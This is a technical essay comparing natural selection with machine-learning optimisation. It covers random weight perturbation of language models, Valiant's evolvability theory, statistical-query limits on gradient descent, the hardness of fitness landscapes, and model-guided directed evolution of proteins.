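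|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, perturbing the output scores was statistically indistinguishable from perturbing the weights. It was better in three and worse in three. For the two larger models in the table, voting alone explains the gain. The smallest model also benefits from selection, because without it too many of the model's answers are wrong for voting to help much.

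Luck inflates the scores of selected copies. In one of Dufour and colleagues' experiments, the best copy gained 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. If 2,000 copies all had a true accuracy of 67% and made unrelated errors, the luckiest would also score about 11 points above its true accuracy. Real copies share many errors, so luck probably adds less than that, but only the score on new questions can serve as a baseline.

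Part of the improvement also comes from better formatting. *Neural Thickets* examined the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to school math questions with a strict checker. RandOpt changed the answers to 31.3% of the test questions from wrong to right. In about three fifths of these cases, the original model had already found the right number but written it in the wrong format. Much of GRPO's gain also came from correcting the format.

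There is some evidence that the weights near a pretrained model have useful structure, and Dufour and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci split the best perturbations into random halves and found that both halves varied along similar directions in all 25 cases. They also merged 500 scored perturbations into one model, which gained 8.1 points on average with a single answer per question, more than half of what 50 votes gained.

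### What pretraining contributed

RandOpt can learn only a limited number of bits about a task. Choosing the best of 5,000 guesses supplies at most 12.3 bits, and choosing the best 50 supplies at most about 400. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 10% to 58% on Countdown with no more information than that, so pretraining must have supplied nearly all of the ability. Voting by the original model uses no information from the 200 questions, and it did about as well as RandOpt in Dufour and colleagues' test.

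Without pretraining, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion parameters. A small experiment in *Neural Thickets* suggests that variety in the pretraining data matters too. In it, a small network that predicts the next value of a signal had to continue a straight line. After pretraining on many kinds of signal, some of 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of the network continued the line well, but none did without pretraining. A network pretrained only on lines was already almost perfect, so guessing did not improve it.

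Good guesses can also become rare as a model improves. This happened partway through Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku run, but ES still made progress. On Countdown, ES raised single-answer accuracy far more than the best single guess did for the Qwen2.5 models, but less than the best guess did for OLMo 3 7B. Pretraining had supplied most of the ability to solve these puzzles, and for most of these models, ES's repeated steps made better use of it than a single guess did.

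## Which functions selection can learn in feasible time

Repeated small steps can beat a single guess only if some of the available steps bring a detectable improvement. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory of natural selection on this condition in *Evolvability* (2009). The theory separates functions that selection can learn with a moderate population in a moderate number of generations from those it can't, including some that other methods learn easily.

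### Valiant's model

An organism in this model meets conditions described by n variables, each on (+1) or off (−1). A variable might record whether a cell is making a particular protein. The organism answers each condition x with a response r(x), which is also +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best response. If condition x occurs with probability D(x), the organism's performance is

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x).

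This is the correlation between r and f. It is 1 if every response is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if none are.

Each generation has three stages:

1. Mutation produces variants of the current function.
2. Each variant meets a sample of conditions and scores +1 for each right response and −1 for each wrong one. Its average is an estimate of its performance.
3. If any variants beat the current function by at least a tolerance t, one of them replaces it. Otherwise a neutral variant, whose score is within t of the current one, takes over. The current function counts as neutral, so it may survive unchanged.

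Let ε be the permitted shortfall from perfect performance. The number of variants, the sample size and 1/t may grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of n and 1/ε. Selection therefore can't act on extremely small differences, since detecting a difference of t takes on the order of 1/t² experiences.

A class of functions is evolvable under the distribution D if one such scheme succeeds for every ideal function in the class and from every starting function. To succeed, the scheme must, with probability above 1 − ε, reach a performance above 1 − ε within a polynomial number of generations. Valiant requires success from any starting function because a population begins each new task with whatever it evolved for the last one.

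Selection acts only on the total score, so it can't use information about which conditions a variant failed or succeeded under. Valiant's reason is that the relation between genes and behavior may be too complicated for mutations to exploit such details.

### Conjunctions, which selection can learn

Suppose the best response is +1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both on, and all combinations of the variables are equally common. An organism that always responds +1 is right a quarter of the time. It can improve by adding or dropping one variable at a time.

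| Organism responds +1 when these are on | Performance |
|---|---|
| nothing required | −0.5 |
| x₅ | 0 |
| x₅, x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₅, x₁, x₂ | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 |

The ideal function does not depend on the variable x₅. Requiring x₅ still helps at first, because the organism was responding far too often, but at the end it helps to drop the requirement.

A monotone conjunction is a function that is on when every variable in some set is on. Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all settings of the variables are equally likely. Mutations add, remove or swap a variable, which gives about n² variants for n variables. While a needed variable is missing, adding it or putting it in place of an unneeded one raises performance. Once all the needed variables are present, only removing unneeded ones raises performance.

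The gains shrink as conjunctions get longer, because a conjunction of k variables is on in only one of every 2ᵏ conditions. The proof limits the organism to about log₂(n/ε) variables so that every useful gain is large enough to detect. If the ideal function has more variables than that, it is on so rarely that a conjunction at the limit almost always agrees with it. Evolution takes on the order of n log(n/ε) generations.

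"Feasible" is a loose standard here, because a polynomial bound alone doesn't establish that a real population could learn the function. In Valiant's proof, each variant gets on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences, which is 10¹⁸ for n = 100 variables and ε = 0.1. Selection may need far fewer, since the proof shows only that this many are enough.

The result also depends on which conditions occur. *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) cites a proof that Valiant's algorithm still converges efficiently if each variable is independently on with the same probability p, for any p between 0 and 1. Conjunctions that require some variables to be off are harder. If the ideal function is rarely on, an organism with many wrong requirements is nearly always right because it almost never responds, and there may be no small change that improves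 it. Valiant shows that starting every run with no requirements avoids this problem.

Few simulations of the model exist. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) describes one that also tests majority functions, whose correct output is the value most variables share. No one had formally established that these functions are evolvable.

### Parity, which it cannot

A parity function is on when an odd number of the variables in some set are on. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and all the wrong ones have equally low fitness.

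Parity functions over two different sets of variables have zero correlation if all conditions are equally likely. At least one variable belongs to only one of the sets, and the conditions can be grouped into pairs that differ only in that variable. Within each pair, one function changes value and the other does not, so the two functions agree on exactly one member of each pair, and therefore on half of all conditions. As a result, an organism that has 49 of 50 variables right performs no better than one with a completely different set.

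Responses that aren't parities don't help much either. For any function r, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to 1. With 50 variables, r can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ parity functions. A polynomial number of variants will almost certainly all score close to zero, whatever the genome's encoding. Valiant derives the general result, that parity is not evolvable, from a 1998 theorem by Michael Kearns.

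Each experience, a condition with its right response, gives a linear equation modulo 2 with one unknown per variable. With 50 variables, 60 random examples determine the set with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly. Adding up the right and wrong responses destroys the information this method uses.

Valiant accepts that parity may look biologically unnatural and treats this as a prediction of the theory: evolution can't depend on learning such functions.

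### Statistical queries

Kearns's theorem concerns a learner that receives averages over examples instead of individual examples. Each statistical query specifies a function ψ(x, y) of a condition x and its correct response y, and the answer is the average of ψ to within a tolerance τ. A few wrong labels have a limited effect on an average, whereas one wrong label can make Gaussian elimination fail. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Wortman Vaughan, 2010) notes that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from noisy labels.

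A correlational query is more restricted. The learner chooses a function φ, and the answer is the average of φ(x)f(x). An organism's performance has the same form, with r in place of φ. Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable if and only if correlational queries can learn it, as the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states the result.

One direction is simple, because a learner with such queries can compute the performance of every variant and imitate selection. For the other direction, Kanade and colleagues describe how evolution can imitate a learner. The genome holds a record of the answers to the learner's queries so far, and each mutation appends a 1 or a 0. Appending a 1 also mixes a little of φ into the organism's responses. If φ correlates clearly with f, performance rises and selection keeps the 1. If the mixture lowers performance, only the 0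 survives. When the record is complete, further mutations produce the function the learner would have chosen.

This route requires mutations that carry out an arbitrary efficient computation on the information recorded in the genome, and there is no evidence that real mutations do. Valiant's definition allows such mutations because it limits only their computing time. This makes the negative results strong, since parity is not evolvable even with such mutations. A proof of evolvability by this route is much weaker evidence about biology than the direct proof for conjunctions.

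### What the restriction to correlations costs

Any query can be split into two parts. Since y is +1 or −1,

ψ(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)y,

where a is half the sum of ψ(x, 1) and ψ(x, −1), and b is half their difference. The average of b(x)y is a correlation. The average of a(x) doesn't involve the ideal function at all, only how often each condition occurs. If the learner knows the distribution of conditions, it can work out this part for itself, so the restriction costs essentially nothing.

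The restriction to correlations matters when the learner doesn't know the distribution. A simple way to learn a monotone conjunction is to check how often each variable is off when the right response is +1. If a variable is ever off in those cases, the conjunction doesn't require it. Calculating this frequency from correlations also requires knowing how often the variable is off overall, which depends on the distribution. Feldman (2011) proved in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* that no scheme in Valiant's original model can evolve conjunctions under every distribution.

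Graded responses remove this limit. Suppose r(x) can be any number from −1 to 1, and the organism's penalty is the squared distance from the ideal response. The average penalty is

E[(r − f)²] = 1 − 2E[rf] + E[r²].

The last term depends only on the organism and the distribution, so it supplies the missing information. If responses are only +1 or −1, that term is always 1 and provides no information. With suitable penalties, evolvability becomes equivalent to learning from all statistical queries, according to *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010). Feldman also gives a simple mutation scheme that uses such penalties to evolve weighted votes of the variables under any distribution, provided that few votes are nearly tied. Performance never falls as they evolve. Parity still cannot evolve in feasible time, because Kearns's theorem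 covers all statistical queries.

### Moving targets and recombination

The ideal function may change while a population is evolving toward it. Kanade and colleagues prove that every evolvable class remains evolvable if this change is slow enough, and that the tolerable change per generation is at least an inverse polynomial. In any generation after the initial ones, the population is close to the current ideal function, except with a small probability.

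The permitted speed of change is easiest to calculate when every imperfect organism has a mutation that clearly improves it. If the best available gain is always at least 1/b, the ideal response can change for up to one in 16b conditions per generation. For gains of at least 0.01, that is one condition in 1,600. The general proof, which repeatedly runs Feldman's imitation of a learner, works only for much slower change.

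Varun Kanade proved that, under certain definitions of recombination and selection, recombination can reduce the number of generations needed from a power of n to a power of log n, where n is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, log₂ n is only about 10. The class of functions must have a learning algorithm that can make many of its queries in parallel. Different members of the population can then test different changes at once, and their descendants can combine the results. This reduces the number of sequential steps, but the population must still be large enough to carry out all the tests.

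### What gradient descent can learn

A gradient is also an average over examples, so it might seem to have the same limits. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that this depends on how precisely the computer calculates it. They limit each derivative to the range from −1 to 1 and round it to a multiple of a step ρ. With b fresh examples in each batch, there are two main cases:

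- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Td/δ), gradient descent can learn nothing beyond what statistical queries can, where T is the number of steps, d the number of parameters and δ a small allowance for error.
- If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner that sees individual examples.

One example changes the average gradient over a batch of b examples by about 1/b, so its effect remains detectable if the gradient is rounded much more finely than that. The average varies randomly by about 1/√b, and rounding much more coarsely than this hides the difference between the batch and the whole population of examples. With rounding precision ρ = 0.001, the first case covers batches of up to 124 examples, and the second requires well over a million. Nobody knows exactly what gradient descent can learn with batch sizes in between.

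The proof builds a model whose gradients contain the answers to questions about the data. Suppose the labels are 0 or 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the model outputs 1 − wΦ(x), with w starting at zero. The model initially outputs 1 for every input, so only examples labeled 0 produce an error. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is then minus the batch average of Φ(x), with examples labeled 1 counted as zero. One gradient step of size 1 therefore sets w to that average.

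If averages over a batch of examples are precise enough, the network can use them to extract a single example. It measures what fraction of the batch begins with 1 and picks a first digit at random in those proportions. It then picks the second digit the same way, using only the examples in a new batch that begin with the first digit. It repeats this until only one example in a batch matches the digits picked so far, and then reads the rest of that example's digits from the averages. Once it has collected enough examples, the network runs an ordinary learning program on them, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination.

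Selection in Valiant's model can't extract an individual example, because that takes many averages over the same batch and each variant gets only one average over its own sample. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof by Ke Yang that a learner limited to one yes-or-no query per batch can't imitate every learner that sees examples, even if the answers are exact averages.

With coarse gradients and a known distribution of conditions, selection and gradient descent can therefore learn the same classes in polynomial time, though not equally fast. Abbe and colleagues count T steps of gradient descent on d parameters as up to Td statistical queries, while a lineage in Feldman's construction resolves one query per generation. The difference is the familiar factor of d, which doesn't appear in a theory that only separates polynomial from exponential time.

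### Ordinary networks

As Abbe and colleagues say, their construction doesn't explain why deep learning works. The network's starting weights contain the entire learning program. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, no single network can learn everything this way. Abbe and colleagues also cite evidence that modest restrictions on the starting weights, such as requiring outputs close to zero, can greatly change what gradient descent can learn.

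Parity remains hard for ordinary networks to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reviews the case where only k of n inputs matter. Learning such a parity takes on the order of nᵏ statistical queries, or about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. With 100 inputs, learning a parity of three takes about a million queries or 10,000 examples, and learning a parity of ten takes about 10²⁰ queries or 10¹⁸ examples. A version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each derivative can learn the parity with about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Researchers conjecture a similar lower bound for ordinary fully connected networks and have proved it under specific assumptions.

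Learning can be difficult even without spurious local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n inputs in a tree of small tables, each of which combines two values. Subject to technical conditions, no spurious local minimum blocks the way to the solution. But from one starting point, every downhill path has order at least n/2, which means roughly that the loss falls only as that power of the distance moved. With 40 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by roughly 10⁻²⁰.

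Such limits are easiest to prove for gradients averaged over all possible examples, with random noise added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that ordinary training uses small batches of individual examples, so the bounds don't automatically apply to it. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) look for limits on learning targets that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs, without relying on the statistical query model.

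### Learning in stages

Both processes can learn a hard function if something rewards the intermediate steps. Valiant calls the biological version "evolvable target pursuit." A population first evolves simple functions that are useful in themselves. Their outputs then serve as extra variables for the next stage, and layers of simple functions can form circuits of any complexity.

Even the parity function becomes easy to learn in stages. To learn the parity of 50 variables, a population could first learn the parity of two, then combine the result with a third, and so on for 49 stages. Each stage has fewer than 5,000 pairs to test, compared with 10¹⁵ possible sets of variables for the whole problem.

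This works only if each partial parity benefits the organism when it appears. Valiant attributes the right sequence of targets to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and earlier evolution, and his theory includes no estimate of how often such sequences occur. In machine learning, a person can supply the sequence by labeling the intermediate results.

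## How long selection takes on hard fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genome and specifies which genomes are one mutation apart. The time selection needs to find a peak depends largely on whether it can improve the parts of a genome separately. If it can, the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. If the benefit of one change depends on others, the time can grow exponentially, even when the landscape has only one peak.

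### Genes that improve independently

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answer the objection that evolution has not had enough time. Suppose that L genes each need a better version, and that a better version of any one gene appears with probability 1/K per round. If all of them had to appear in the same round, the wait would be about K^L rounds. But selection keeps each improved gene while the others are still waiting. After r rounds, the expected number of unimproved genes is L(1 − 1/K)^r, which falls to one when

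r = ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)) ≈ K ln L.

For 20,000 genes and K = 40, this gives about 390 rounds, and a more exact formula gives about 414. Waiting for all the genes at once would take about 10^32,041 rounds. (The paper prints 10^34,040, which is a slip.)

The value of K is based on the assumption that each gene gets 250 new mutations per year, of which one in 10,000 is favorable. A round is therefore a year, and the model replaces every gene in about 400 years. That is far too fast, because most favorable mutations die out by chance and the rest take many generations to spread. If only one favorable mutation in 50 survives, K rises to 2,000 and replacing every gene takes about 21,000 years, not counting the time the mutations take to spread.

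The conclusion depends much more on another assumption, that which version of a gene is better doesn't depend on the other genes. The model works like the version of the weasel program that locks correct letters in place.

### Flat landscapes

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) ask how long a population takes to find a function it doesn't yet have. In their basic model, all sequences that lack the function are equally fit, so the population drifts until it reaches one that has it. The target is broad and includes every sequence that differs from a central one in at most a certain fraction of positions.

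Chatterjee and colleagues consider a target made up of all DNA sequences that differ from a center sequence in at most a given fraction of positions. They prove that the expected time to reach the target is exponential in the length of the sequence if that fraction is less than three quarters, and polynomial if it is more. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the center in about three quarters of its positions, and drift pulls sequences toward that distance. For example, when half the positions are wrong, a random mutation has a 1 in 6 chance of correcting one and a 1 in 2 chance of spoiling a correct one.

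Suppose a sequence of 1,000 letters, about the length of an average bacterial gene, succeeds if at least half its letters are right. About 10⁵³⁸ sequences qualify, but they make up only one in 10⁶⁴ of the total. Reaching one of them by drift takes on the order of 10⁶⁴ mutations, while bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Even 10³⁰ independent lineages would make only about 10⁴⁴ attempts in that time. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

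Even when a search starts only a few mutations from the target, the expected time is still exponential, because most lineages drift away and take exponentially long to return. But a few lineages reach the target directly, so the search succeeds if something keeps supplying new starting points close to it. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and suggest gene duplication as one source. If a copy of a 1,000-letter gene is two specific mutations from a useful sequence, the chance that its next two mutations are the right ones is about 1 in 4.5 million. For a fixed number of missing mutations, the number of copies needed grows only as a power of the gene's length.

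This moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, since evolution must already have produced a similar gene. Chatterjee and colleagues propose a laboratory test in which researchers damage a known gene with a few mutations and count how many copies recover.

### Learning within a lifetime

Learning can give a flat fitness landscape a slope. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms whose neural networks had 20 possible connections, with only one useful arrangement out of 2²⁰. Each connection had a gene that fixed it as present, fixed it as absent, or left it for the organism to set. During its life, an organism tried random settings for the connections left open and kept the useful arrangement if it found it. Its offspring inherited its genes but not the settings it had learned.

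Suppose an organism has ten correct genes and ten switches. Each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so 1,000 trials give the organism about a 62% chance of at least one success. With 11 correct genes and nine switches, that chance rises to 86%. Selection can therefore favor the eleventh correct gene, which without learning would give no advantage until all 20 were correct.

The simulated population of learning organisms found the useful network after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Selection did little to replace the last few switches with fixed genes, because an organism could learn the right settings for those switches in a few trials.

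Learning reduces the number of organisms needed, but not necessarily the number of trials. If 1,000 organisms make 1,000 trials each, one generation makes about as many trials as there are arrangements. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. The organism must also recognize the useful arrangement when it finds it. They describe their single spike of fitness as extreme and unrealistic, and say that the effect matters little if natural landscapes already slope toward good solutions.

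### A long climb to a nearby peak

Selection can be slow to reach a peak even when every step leads uphill. On a smooth landscape, the better version of each site never depends on the other sites, so a climb over n sites with two versions each takes at most n steps. On a semismooth landscape, one site may determine whether a change at another helps, but no two sites do this to each other at the same time. Such a landscape still has only one peak, and an uphill path of at most n steps leads there from every genome, but selection may take a much longer path.

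*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019) describes an example by the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev. In the four-site version, a population that always adopts the fittest single mutant takes six steps to reach a peak two mutations away.

| Step | Fittest mutant each time | Fitness | Shortest route | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
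| 0 | 0000 | 2 | 0000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1000 | 4 | 0010 | 3 |
| 2 | 1100 | 6 | 0011 | 16 |
| 3 | 1110 | 8 | | |
| 4 | 1111 | 12 | | |
| 5 | 0111 | 14 | | |
| 6 | 0011 | 16 | | |

The population does not take the short route because the first step on that route brings a smaller gain. Each additional pair of sites doubles the number of steps in the climb and then adds two more. With 20 sites the climb takes 2,046 steps, although the peak is still two mutations from the start.

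Strimbu simulated the 20-site landscape with 200 organisms and random mutations. In a typical run, the population took about 2,900 generations to reach the peak, first moving to an average of eight mutations from it. On a smooth landscape of the same size, populations took about 750 generations. Simulating one genome length can't show how the time grows with length, but the population did take the detour under more realistic conditions than the theorem assumes.

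Choosing at random among the fitter mutants, called random climbing here, avoids some of these traps. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) identifies a large class of single-peaked landscapes that random climbing solves quickly, including some where always taking the largest gain takes exponentially many steps. But random climbing can also take a number of steps exponential in the cube root of n, even on a semismooth landscape, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) shows by adapting a theorem from linear programming.

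### Landscapes that defeat every climbing rule

Kaznatcheev also proved that some landscapes have no short uphill path from certain genomes to a local peak. The proof uses a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if fast programs can supply a first candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbor or report that none exists. Solving the problem means finding any local peak, by any method. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

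Biologists often use the NK model, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and those of K other genes. When K is 0, the landscape is smooth. When K is 1, a program can find the highest peak in polynomial time. Kaznatcheev showed that when K is 2, finding even a local peak is PLS-complete.

He did this by translating a known PLS-complete problem into genes. The problem has many switches and a list of clauses. Each clause specifies a desired setting for each of two switches and adds a reward to the total if at least one switch is in its desired setting. In the translation, each clause becomes a gene linked to the two genes that represent its switches, and the rewards become fitness. Uphill paths in the original problem correspond to uphill paths on the fitness landscape.

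Some NK landscapes with K = 2 have genomes from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long, so any rule that accepts only fitter single mutants is slow from there. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If some problems in PLS can't be solved in polynomial time, then no efficiently computable process can find a peak on all NK landscapes with K = 2, even with recombination or drift across valleys.

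Some of these landscapes are easy for a designer who knows how the sites interact. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) construct a chain of eight-site groups, each linked only to its neighbors. From one starting genome, every uphill path is exponentially long. But known algorithms that use the chain's structure find the highest peak in polynomial time.

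Other structures guarantee short climbs. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, prove that if sites with two versions interact only in pairs, and the links form no loops, every climb over n sites takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps. For 100 sites that is 5,050. Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, allows loops if every interaction involves at least one of k sites. Always taking the fittest mutant then needs at most

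2^(2k) × (n − k + 1)

steps. For 100 sites and k = 5, the limit is about 98,000. It grows exponentially with k but only linearly with n.

### The gains on a long climb

Exponentially long climbs require extremely small gains. If every step multiplies fitness by at least 1 + s, and the peak is F times as fit as the start, the number of steps is at most

ln F / ln(1 + s).

If each step raises fitness by at least 1% and the peak is 1,000 times as fit as the starting point, a climb takes at most 694 steps on any landscape. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons derive a related bound from the numerical size of the interactions.

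In the 20-site example, fitness reaches 5,116 at the peak, and many steps near the top add only 2, an advantage of 0.04%. In a population of 200, chance mostly overwhelms differences that small. The same construction with 60 sites needs about two billion steps, some of which raise fitness by less than one part in a billion. A real population would stop making steady progress long before finishing such a climb, at a genome that no single mutation noticeably improves but that could still be far below the peak.

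Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper, as summarized in the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, connects hard landscapes with long-running laboratory experiments. In one experiment, *E. coli* were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This is consistent with a hard landscape but is weak evidence for one. In his 2013 paper, Kaznatcheev cites an estimate that as few as 100 beneficial mutations had spread in the first 20,000 generations, and concedes that the bacteria may have been crossing small valleys between easily found peaks.

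### Gradient descent in the worst case

Gradient descent has the same kind of worst case. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) prove that finding a point where it stops in a bounded region is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the problems that belong to both PLS and another class called PPAD. At such a point, the gradient is zero or the boundary prevents further improvement.

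A typical PPAD problem gives one end of a path through an exponentially large network and asks for the other end, or an end of any other path. A program can quickly compute the next and previous points on a path, but following it to the end may take exponentially many steps. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS. The hardness result holds even for functions of two parameters, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many parameters.

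Gradient descent's problem is in PPAD ∩ PLS, which is part of PLS, so it is formally no harder than finding a peak on the worst fitness landscapes, and it is probably easier. But if both problems are intractable, as researchers believe, worst-case hardness gives little basis for preferring either method.

The hardness again depends on precision. Since each suitable gradient step guarantees a certain decrease in the loss, the number of steps with a large gradient is limited. If the largest curvature is C and the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, gradient descent without boundaries reaches a gradient of length ε within

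2CΔ/ε²

steps, however many parameters there are. With C = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps, and each additional decimal place multiplies the limit by 100. Fearnley and colleagues need exponentially small values of ε for their hardness result, and point out that gradient descent otherwise takes polynomial time.

Similar results hold for losses used in machine learning, such as the triplet loss, which rewards placing similar items closer together than dissimilar ones. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that finding a local optimum of this loss is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD ∩ PLS, and that gradient methods take exponential time on some instances. Like the theorems about evolution, these results show that hard cases exist but don't show that they are common.

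### Measured landscapes

Biologists can find out how common hard landscapes are in nature only by measuring them. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, worried that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak and leave it there. For decades biologists could check this only on a very small scale. According to Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper, the largest complete landscape then available covered six sites.

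In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. Fitness depended on how well the bacteria grew in the presence of the drug. The team varied nine DNA positions that encode three neighboring amino acids, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations (*Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning*).

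The landscape has 514 peaks, but Papkou and colleagues found many uphill paths to the highest ones. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compares these highest peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn, because their slopes are so wide that many genotypes start on them.

The landscape has few peaks for its size. According to the review *How far can you go?*, only 17,774 of the variants were viable. Shuffling the measured fitness values among all the genotypes would make about 8,000 of the viable ones peaks. The real landscape has far fewer because genotypes one mutation apart tend to have similar fitness.

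Other protein landscapes used to test search methods are similar. *How far can you go?* describes a separate study of dihydrofolate reductase, by D'Costa and colleagues, in which mutations interacted extensively but most starting sequences could still reach the highest peak. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* compares five protein landscapes. The three landscapes in which only three amino acids vary, including the one for dihydrofolate reductase, have relatively few local peaks and an accessible highest peak. They also come closest to a model in which each change contributes independently.

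Small landscapes may therefore be unusually easy, and theory gives some reason to expect more trouble when many genes interact. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, study random landscapes in which each gene interacts with a fixed fraction of all the others. These landscapes have exponentially many nearly optimal genomes that are no more alike than random genomes. Close to the maximum, no path of small changes connects such distant genomes without losing fitness. At lower fitness levels, such paths usually exist if the fraction of interacting genes is small enough.

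The *E. coli* measurements can't show whether climbing time grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of sites, because they cover only one landscape size, nine sites. That is about 1% of the length of an average bacterial gene.

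## Compare blind mutation with model-guided proposals in proteins and programs

Once biologists have measured every variant on a landscape, researchers can replay a search on it many times and change one part at a time, such as the source of the candidates. Natural selection works with whatever mutations occur, but a protein engineer can use a statistical model to choose the next variants, and a programmer can have a language model rewrite a program. When mutations interact strongly, model-guided proposals often yield better variants than blind mutation with the same number of evaluations. Much of that advantage can come from knowledge built into the model before the search.

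### Changing only the proposals

When the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm searched for a hidden string of digits, it lost most of its efficiency in producing candidates. To measure the benefit of better proposals, an experimenter can run two searches that differ only in how they produce candidates, with the same starting point, scoring procedure, selection rule and number of evaluations. The difference in their active information is that benefit in bits.

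That number doesn't show where the bits came from. A model may have gotten them from the evaluations in the search, from earlier data, or from a physical theory that someone programmed into it. The number also leaves out the resources used to make each proposal.

### A round of directed evolution

Directed evolution is a way of breeding proteins in the laboratory. An engineer starts with a protein that does the desired job at least weakly, then repeats three steps:

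1. Make variants of its gene. Error-prone PCR copies the gene with random mistakes, while site-saturation mutagenesis replaces the amino acid at one chosen position with each of the 19 others.
2. Put the genes into bacteria, which produce the proteins, and measure how well each protein works. Engineers call this screening.
3. Keep the best variant as the parent for the next round.

The mutations are blind only in part, since the engineer chooses the positions to vary or the rate of copying errors.

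A machine-learning-assisted round usually changes several positions at once. The engineer measures a sample of the variants and sequences their genes to identify each one's mutations. A model learns to predict fitness from sequence and then scores all the untested variants (nearly 160,000 if four positions can vary). The engineer makes and measures the most promising ones.

Active learning retrains the model on each round of measurements before choosing the next variants. The choice can take the model's uncertainty into account. Thompson sampling, for example, randomly picks one of the many functions that fit the data and tests the variants that this function ranks highest.

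The simplest model adds up a separate effect for each mutation. For four positions, it has 77 parameters, 19 effects per position plus a baseline. Measuring the parent and its 76 single mutants provides the data to fit them all. If the effects really do add up, these measurements are enough to identify the best of all 160,000 variants.

A more elaborate model can help only if mutations interact. Interactions between pairs of positions would add 6 × 19² = 2,166 parameters, far more than a few hundred measurements can determine, so the model also has to rely on assumptions or earlier knowledge.

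### Simulations on measured landscapes

GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, became the standard test because biologists had measured 149,361 of the 160,000 possible variants at four of its positions. *Machine Learning-Assisted Directed Evolution Navigates a Combinatorial Epistatic Fitness Landscape*, a December 2020 preprint by Wittmann, Yue and Arnold, simulated thousands of searches through these variants. Its baseline was a greedy walk, which tries every amino acid at one position, keeps the best, and moves on to the next.

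About 92% of the variants have less than 1% of the best variant's fitness, so a random training sample contains mostly low-fitness variants. Wittmann and colleagues therefore also drew training samples from variants that a physical model of the protein's structure predicted to be stable. The table adds the chance that random sampling would find the best variant, and the resulting active information.

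| Method | Variants measured | Found the best variant | Active information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 80 | 0.05% | 0 |
| Greedy walk | 80 | 1.2% | 4.5 |
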